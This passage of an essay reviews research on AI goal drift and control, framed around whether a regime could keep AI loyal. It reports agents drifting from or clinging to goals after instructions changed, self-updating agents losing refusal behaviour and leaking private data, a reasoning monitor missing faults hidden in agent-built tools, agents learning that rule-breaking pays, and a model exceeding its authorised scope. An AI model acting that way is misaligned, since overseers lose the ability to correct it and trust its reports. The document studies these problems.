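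Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying patterns in their own past behaviour. When the researchers replaced an agent's earlier actions with nonsense, it drifted more as the nonsense accumulated, whereas a long stretch of filler text had much less effect. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, so the researchers treat this as suggestive. The agents drifted even though their written instructions stayed available to them, word for word, the whole time.

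*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test over 30 steps with newer models and found practically no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison. The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Several continued its mistakes, and others seemed to recognise the right goal but failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. Nine copies that read the same bad record may therefore all inherit the same mistake.

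Menon and colleagues also found the opposite failure. When they rewrote an agent's instructions partway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new one. Even an AI meant to obey its ruler might therefore keep pursuing conquest after he had given it up.

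These experiments used short games with two clearly opposed goals, and the goals came from written instructions rather than training. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, because it is already too easy for the best agent. The trend across studies favours the regime, but an agent's keeping its goal for a few dozen trading quarters is weak evidence that it would do so through thirty years of government.

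Better models haven't solved the wider problem of control either. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This isn't necessarily drift, because a model can overstep its authority while still pursuing the goal it was given. But a regime that gave an AI control of its army would need to prevent both drift and overstepping.

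### Agents that learn on the job

The agents in the trading game kept nothing between runs, but a state's AI would have to keep what it learned. Experiments on agents that update themselves are less reassuring.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that wrote down useful strategies as it solved ordinary software problems. Before it had these notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of note-taking, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that smaller models gradually became less safe as they trained themselves on tasks they had made up, though no one had tried to make the models less safe in either case.

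*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. Updating helped them finish 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for assistants that couldn't update, but it also led to more safety failures, such as giving out private information. The researchers searched for tasks on which only the updated assistants failed. Across all the tasks they tried during the search, the updated assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others in 833 (24%). This gap is probably too large, since the researchers kept revising tasks to widen it. The paper also reports failures in 316 of 720 tests for the updated assistants and none for the others, but that comparison is misleading by itself because the search had selected for this difference.

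In a small test of supervision from the same study, a monitor that read the assistants' reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst with assistants that had rewritten their tools, catching only about 55% of their harmful outputs. Their reasoning could look harmless even when the fault was in a tool they had built earlier.

Most of these failures were bad habits rather than new aims. An assistant that learns to give complete answers, and then gives them to the wrong person, is still trying to help. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) comes closer to a change of aims. It describes agents that start out following rules, discover that breaking them brings higher rewards, and shift towards serving their own interests. This behaviour can spread through a group of agents. If a regime rewarded its local AI systems for calm streets, some might learn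 to report calm they hadn't produced, as Chinese officials reported reductions in poverty they hadn't achieved.

### When people and AI learn from each other

Ruler-directed AI has a further difficulty, because the people who set its aims also listen to it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of feedback loop. In the model, people each estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and tell an AI their estimates. The AI combines these and reports the result back. Each person treats the report as fresh evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly and grows more certain.

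Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1,

the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. If the product is lower, the group eventually finds the right one. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause the error. With a ruling committee of nine, both weights would have to exceed one third, which isn't much for colleagues who consult a trusted adviser every day.

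Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people discussing controversial topics with an AI authority over many rounds. Opinions converged, usually near one extreme. The same small model played all the people and the authority, which makes the convergence less surprising. Their evidence from real users is mixed. In about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Variety tended to turn downwards when a new version of a model arrived, though not on every measure, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

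The formal model is about facts, so it applies most directly to beliefs that support an aim. A ruling committee that half suspected a minority of plotting could become certain of it by consulting an AI that had learned the suspicion from the committee. The model also raises a problem for any government that tried to keep its AI up to date by retraining it on each new generation's beliefs. If young people had learned most of their beliefs from the AI, the government would be retraining the AI on the AI's own opinions.

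### Why drift is not correction

Value drift would not necessarily restore the correction that crises no longer provide once AI absorbs them, because an AI that loses its aims can acquire worse ones, or ones that have nothing to do with people. The coding agent, for example, changed considerably for the worse when it stopped refusing harmful requests.

In one experiment, though, drift would have been the better outcome. Menon and colleagues had AI agents manage the queue in a simulated emergency room and told them to see insured patients before uninsured ones. The agents came under pressure to abandon this rule from hospital messages and from the deaths of patients, who had a 20% chance of dying at each step if they were in critical condition. Most of the recent models kept putting insured patients first, which the researchers counted as resisting drift. But they were also following a cruel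 rule as the evidence against it mounted, which is what a regime with bad aims would want from its AI.

The direction of drift probably depends on how developers trained the model. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that clashed with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily dropped those instructions but were much more reluctant to drop the values. If a regime built its AI on a model trained in a freer country, the AI might drift towards milder aims. If the regime trained its own model from the beginning, the underlying values would be the regime's, and the AI might drift back to the founders' aims after a milder ruler had given it new ones.

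If a regime aimed to exterminate a minority, almost any change in its aims might reduce the killing. But drift in those aims would give people no new power to remove their rulers. It might also shift power from the rulers to an AI whose goals nobody had chosen.

### Reasoning its way to an objection

An AI might also come to reject its aims for good reasons. For example, it could notice that everything the founders said in defence of their own people applies equally to the people they persecuted.

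Finnveden and colleagues allow for this. If moral truths exist, and careful thinkers tend to discover and act on them, then institutions that took philosophy seriously might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever their original aims. The authors think something similar could happen without moral truths, if AI systems had reason to cooperate with distant civilisations that think as they do. In either case, their claim that AI could preserve many different sets of values would hold only for institutions that refused to ask some philosophical questions.

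The AI would have to act on the truth as well as discover it. An atheist can explain an argument for the existence of God, and predict whom it will convince, without starting to pray. An AI could likewise understand the case against persecution and use it to predict which citizens would object. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. If that is possible for people, it is probably possible for AI, particularly for an AI whose goal is a formula separate from its reasoning. An AI whose values are spread through its reasoning seems more open to persuasion, but bad arguments could persuade it too.

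A regime could try to prevent such reasoning altogether. The resets and retests that stop accidental drift would also stop the AI from changing its mind through reflection, and the filter for troublesome arguments could block most of moral philosophy.

Such a filter would make it harder for the regime to adapt, because angry people make moral arguments. If the filter removed every complaint that called the government unjust, it would also remove much of the warning of a revolt. The regime could instead have one AI read the complaints, report only that rents in two cities were too high, and then be reset. This might work for rents but would work less well for objections to the regime itself.

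Bans on ideas also tend to suppress useful knowledge. In 1948 the Soviet Union in effect outlawed genetics, which its leaders regarded as a bourgeois science, and Soviet plant breeding suffered until the mid-1960s.

*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) offers a loose analogy from small neural networks trained on one task after another. Networks that kept practising old examples remembered the old tasks, although their internal representations gradually changed. When the researchers held an old representation in place, the networks learned later tasks less well. A representation isn't an aim, and these networks were far simpler than a system that could govern. But if a large AI's aims were bound up with its knowledge, freezing the aims might slow its learning. The result also suggests that much of the change detected by tools that look for drift inside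 an AI might be harmless.

A regime with serious rivals couldn't accept slower learning, so it would have to rely on its tests to detect whether the AI was becoming less committed to the aims it was defending.
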